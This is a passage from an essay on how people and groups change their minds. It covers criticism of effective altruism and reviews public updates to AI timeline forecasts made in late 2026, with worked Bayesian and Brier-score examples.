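The exercise deals only with fear, which is part of the problem. Matthews had told Galef how he usually recovers from such criticism. If someone complains that effective altruists neglect structural change in government, he thinks that the critic has a point but that structural change is very hard, and he feels at peace once he has fitted the complaint into his old view. Galef said her experience was similar. Feeling calm makes it possible to examine a criticism, but people can also become calm by explaining it away. Matthews's answer may be correct, but a person could respond to every criticism this way, conceding something each time and never changing a conclusion.

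Kling doubts that so much openness is good for groups. He argues that an individual may gain from questioning their own beliefs, but a group gains from rewarding loyalty and stifling dissent, at least up to a point. A society in which anything goes could lose out to one that demands sacrifice from its members. He suspects that this conflict between individual and group interests explains why soldier mindset is so hard to give up.

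Galef gives a partial reply in her book, in a passage Kling quotes at the head of his review. She writes that human instincts evolved in a world that suited soldiers, but "it's a scout's world now", because people's happiness depends less on fitting in with the groups they were born into. This helps individuals, who can leave, but it does not show that open groups last, and the freedom to move can work against them. The reviewer on The Motte had spent a lot of time on r/FeMRADebates, a forum on gender politics that Galef praises for rules such as a ban on insults and generalisations. He found it less impressive in later years and blamed "evaporative cooling", in which the moderate members leave first, so that those who remain are more extreme and drive out the next most moderate.

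A better answer to Kling's objection is that groups, like individuals, can stay committed to a goal while revising their beliefs about how to reach it. The Humane League, an animal rights organisation, used to picket laboratories that tested on animals. When it evaluated the campaign, it found that the pickets rarely worked and saved few animals when they did. It switched to pressuring agricultural companies and helped far more animals. Kling's objection still applies to groups held together by a shared belief, and those groups are the least likely to reward a member for questioning it.

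### How a newcomer can tell

Most groups welcome people who come round to their position. Activists love a former opponent, and a church may celebrate a convert, so a newcomer learns very little from seeing such people applauded. The newcomer can learn more by finding respected members who moved away from the group's position and seeing whether the others still invite them to speak and quote their work.

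The direction of a group's updates is also informative, but only over many questions. Suppose a group is 80% confident that a charity's programme works, and a trial is coming. If a good result would raise its confidence to 95% and the group gives that result a four in five chance, a bad result should lower its confidence to 20%, because 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% is 80%. Otherwise the group would expect the trial to change its confidence on average, and should have changed it already. A group that reasons well may therefore become more confident most of the time, as long as it makes larger moves in the other direction when the news is bad. If it treats good results as proof but calls bad ones "complicated", it is updating only towards its own views.

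Newcomers can apply Galef's sign of having good critics to a group by asking members to name a critic they respect and explain what that critic gets right. On Mindscape, she distinguished between having no time for an unlikely idea and getting angry when anyone else investigates it. The first is reasonable, but the anger suggests that something other than the idea's unlikelihood is bothering them. A stubborn disagreement is weaker evidence against a group. Galef now thinks that two honest, intelligent people can still fail to agree, because their other beliefs affect how they read the evidence.

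Agreement within the group needs checking as well. If most members already held an opinion when they joined, their number adds little to the case for it. The opinion deserves more weight if many of them reached it later by investigating it separately. Galef describes how Barack Obama, as president, tested advisers who agreed with him by pretending to have changed his mind and asking them to explain why they held the view he had supposedly dropped. A newcomer usually can't run that test, but can watch what happens when a group's leader really does change position. If all the members adopt the new position within a week and nobody asks for the reasons, they are deferring to the leader.

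## Changing your mind in public about AI

Rationalists and effective altruists who change their minds about AI often publish a post about it. Many of these posts are about timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, plans to revise its timelines every quarter. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier, after a previous revision had moved them later, and included the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

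Sceptics publish their views too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one sceptic describes looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 over other people's failed forecasts, then realising that being right wouldn't count unless they had made a public prediction.

### What a useful update contains

A public update to a forecast is most useful when it gives the old estimate and its date, the new estimate, the evidence for the change, and what would reverse it. The date lets readers look up what the forecaster said at the time, which matters because people tend to remember their old views as more accurate than they were.

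The forecaster Robert de Neufville does most of this in a few sentences of *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He links to his claim of a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, says he thinks they are close now, and cites a tournament in which AI systems held five of the top ten places. He also mentions that he works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so readers know he has an interest in the conclusion.

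Old and new estimates should be compared only if they measure the same thing. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. They explained in a note added that November that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. According to a project statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the project's new medians. That comparison made the change of mind look bigger than it was.

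One piece of evidence can also move two estimates by different amounts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to findings about AI speeding up AI research. They made him think it much more likely that AI would soon fully automate the research, but only moderately more likely that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

When people explain a change of mind, the part they most easily leave out is what would change it back. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, comes close to including this. He had seen fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025. He writes that such progress might have meant AI completing, by August, half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. This had not happened. The length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days,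 compared with 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before, but not dramatically faster. A marker like this is most convincing when the forecaster writes it down beforehand, because it is easy to choose one afterwards that fits the conclusion.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone by a set date. Then a research result appears that had a 60% chance of appearing if AI will reach the milestone by then, and a 20% chance if it won't.

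Before the result, there was a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance that the milestone was coming and the result would appear, and a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance that the milestone was not coming and the result would appear anyway. The result therefore had a 28% chance of appearing, and seeing it should raise the estimate from 20% to 0.12 ÷ 0.28, or about 43%. If the result had not appeared, the estimate should have fallen to 0.08 ÷ 0.72, or about 11%.

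The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 20% (0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% ≈ 20%). As with the group awaiting a charity trial, a forecaster who expects the estimate to rise on average should raise it now.

We can judge the update afterwards by squaring the difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the milestone arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The average of this penalty over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower is better. The table also includes a forecaster who overreacts by jumping to 80%. The last column gives the average penalty if the true chance is 43%.

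| Estimate | Milestone arrives | It does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no update) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 43% (correct update) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 80% (overreaction) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The correct update is the best policy, but it has a 57% chance of making this forecast worse, because the milestone will probably not arrive. The forecaster who jumps to 80% would have done better on average by ignoring the result. But if the milestone arrives, that forecaster gets the best score of the three, and probably the most praise, for overreacting.

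Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions. Calibration is one test, but a forecaster can pass it without knowing much. If a fifth of a large set of milestones arrive, someone who gives 20% to every one is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. A forecaster who gets evidence as good as the result above on each question, and updates correctly every time, will also be calibrated but score a better 0.14.

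### The updates of November 2026

Early that month METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Within three weeks several well-known forecasters had announced new timelines.

The AI Futures Project published one of the most precise changes of mind. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term refers roughly to AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human research team working without AI. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said the superhuman AI researcher would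 probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main reason was the METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to suspect the model. They listed possible explanations for its failure and asked readers to correct any mistakes.

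This update has a dated old estimate, a new one and a clear account of the evidence. Because it depends on a single report, it also suggests what should move the estimate back. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress were only 1.3 times the historical rate, and a figure near that would remove much of the case for 2027. The milestone is harder to check because it depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it will probably never face.

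Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, announced a larger but less exact change in his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

Patel cites the METR report and Anthropic's statement that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Progress in mathematics also influenced him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the subject. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI producing deep new questions, but argues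 that this matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians want new understanding while AI companies mainly want methods that work, and AI is good at trying a large number of methods.

Patel's reasons are easy to examine, but his old estimate is vague and he reconstructs it from memory. An episode summary from the Limitless Podcast records an earlier, firmer estimate of a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can, which is a lower bar than beating the best experts in every field, so his change of mind may be even larger than the essay suggests. Eleven days after the essay, Patel (2026) responded to readers' criticisms in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, starting with a man who had asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI.

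News coverage of the new timelines was sometimes much vaguer. The headline of Croxton's (2026) Defense One article, *'I was seriously wrong'*, read that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Nobody can score this forecast, because "may" gives no probability, and the headline leaves out what the experts had expected before.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new timelines were moving in the right direction, but late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asks what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say, given what the AI companies had already disclosed, and tells them, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He is applying the rule about foreseeable changes. The AI Futures Project's record slightly supports his criticism, since its revisions in April, August and November 2026 all moved towards earlier dates. But three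 revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

### Holding a view, and taking one back

The researcher Ege Erdil did not join the move to 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 AI would improve itself until it surpassed every human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

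The two men agreed that this was not a huge difference in probability. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four. The hypothetical result above, which was three times as likely if the milestone was coming as if it wasn't, would raise his estimate to 43%, close to even odds. Both men could therefore well be reasoning honestly about the same report.

Erdil also made shorter-term predictions, so others can check whether he was wrong long before 2040. He thinks that by the end of 2027, AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He may also have changed his mind already, since he was a guest on a 2025 podcast episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

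Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the opposite direction to the crowd. He had written an explanation of the METR report that largely confirmed its findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he says he has become less and less comfortable with that position. His earlier calculation assumed that AI made each researcher seven times faster. He realised that, if this were true, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies that AI makes them about 1.3 times faster.

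The OpenAI question compared the newest AI with an older model, so AI's full effect may be larger than 1.3, and Tadepalli expects that it is. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI. His post is a good public update because it names the earlier calculation and the step he no longer believes.

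### Whether updating improves forecasts

The best evidence comes from forecasts about world politics. In 2020 Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed a four-year forecasting tournament with almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their estimates often and in small steps, while less skilled ones tended to repeat their first estimate or make rare, large changes. But people who follow the news closely will revise more often and also know more, so a poor forecaster might gain little from revising more often.

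Revising a forecast in small steps also suits some subjects better than others. When a trend speeds up, a forecaster who moves a little at a time can stay behind it for years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. This doesn't prove that superforecasters did worse because they revised cautiously, since they may have known less about AI.

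Todd scored himself as well. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of the five formal forecasts he checked, three were within his range and two were much too slow. He traces the errors to his doubt about whether a recent acceleration would last, which led him to forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Finding this cause is more useful than apologizing for each miss, because it might affect other forecasts. He says that he corrected the problem by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

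Argument alone may move people very little. In a project that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The two groups had come to understand each other's arguments fairly well, but they could find few events before 2030 that would bring their estimates much closer together. People in that position can describe what would change their minds and still have to wait decades to see it.

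Forecasters can agree more easily about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of what Todd found in earlier forecasts.

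### Applause, company and one-sided arguments

A community that admires changes of mind gives people a reason to exaggerate them. "I was seriously wrong" makes a better headline than "I have gone from 20% to 43%", even though the second may be more accurate. Scoring predictions helps because dramatic updates earn no extra credit, but the scores come long after people have praised the update. Until then, a community could give posts like Erdil's predictions as much attention as dramatic reversals.

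Moving with the group is harder to detect, since good evidence should change many people's minds at once. The updates of November 2026 were not independent. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on the METR report, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on large parts of his essay. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A reader who treats the three announcements as separate reasons to believe in short timelines is counting much of the same evidence three times.

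Social pressure can affect the forecasts themselves too. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suggests that "social pressures and vibes" may have largely determined the conclusions of some earlier AI forecasts. The commenter suspects that if one number had been different, the forecasters would have adjusted others to keep the answer respectable, but presents this as one possibility and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. In November 2026 the group at least did not settle on one answer. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were going too far too fast.

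People can also adopt a large conclusion after hearing only one side. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes this danger in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He read books of fringe ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he didn't know, his feeling convinced was almost no evidence that an argument was right, and that it was sensible to refuse to accept some arguments even when he couldn't find the flaw.

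Suppose a skilled writer has a 90% chance of producing a persuasive case that an AI milestone is coming if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A reader who gave the milestone a 20% chance should raise that estimate to only about 22% after finding the case persuasive. The argument deserves more weight if it contains facts that would be hard to find if its conclusion were false, or if it holds up against a good opponent's objections.

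A reader persuaded by Patel could therefore turn to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares projections from METR's tests with data on how AI performs in real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections overstate the length of task that AI can handle 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. This is a strong reason to distrust forecasts that treat test results as a measure of real work. It counts less against METR's separate finding that Anthropic's research has sped up, because AI could help a great deal with short tasks and still fail at long ones.

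Refusing to be persuaded also has drawbacks. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI did so in less than two years, and Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.
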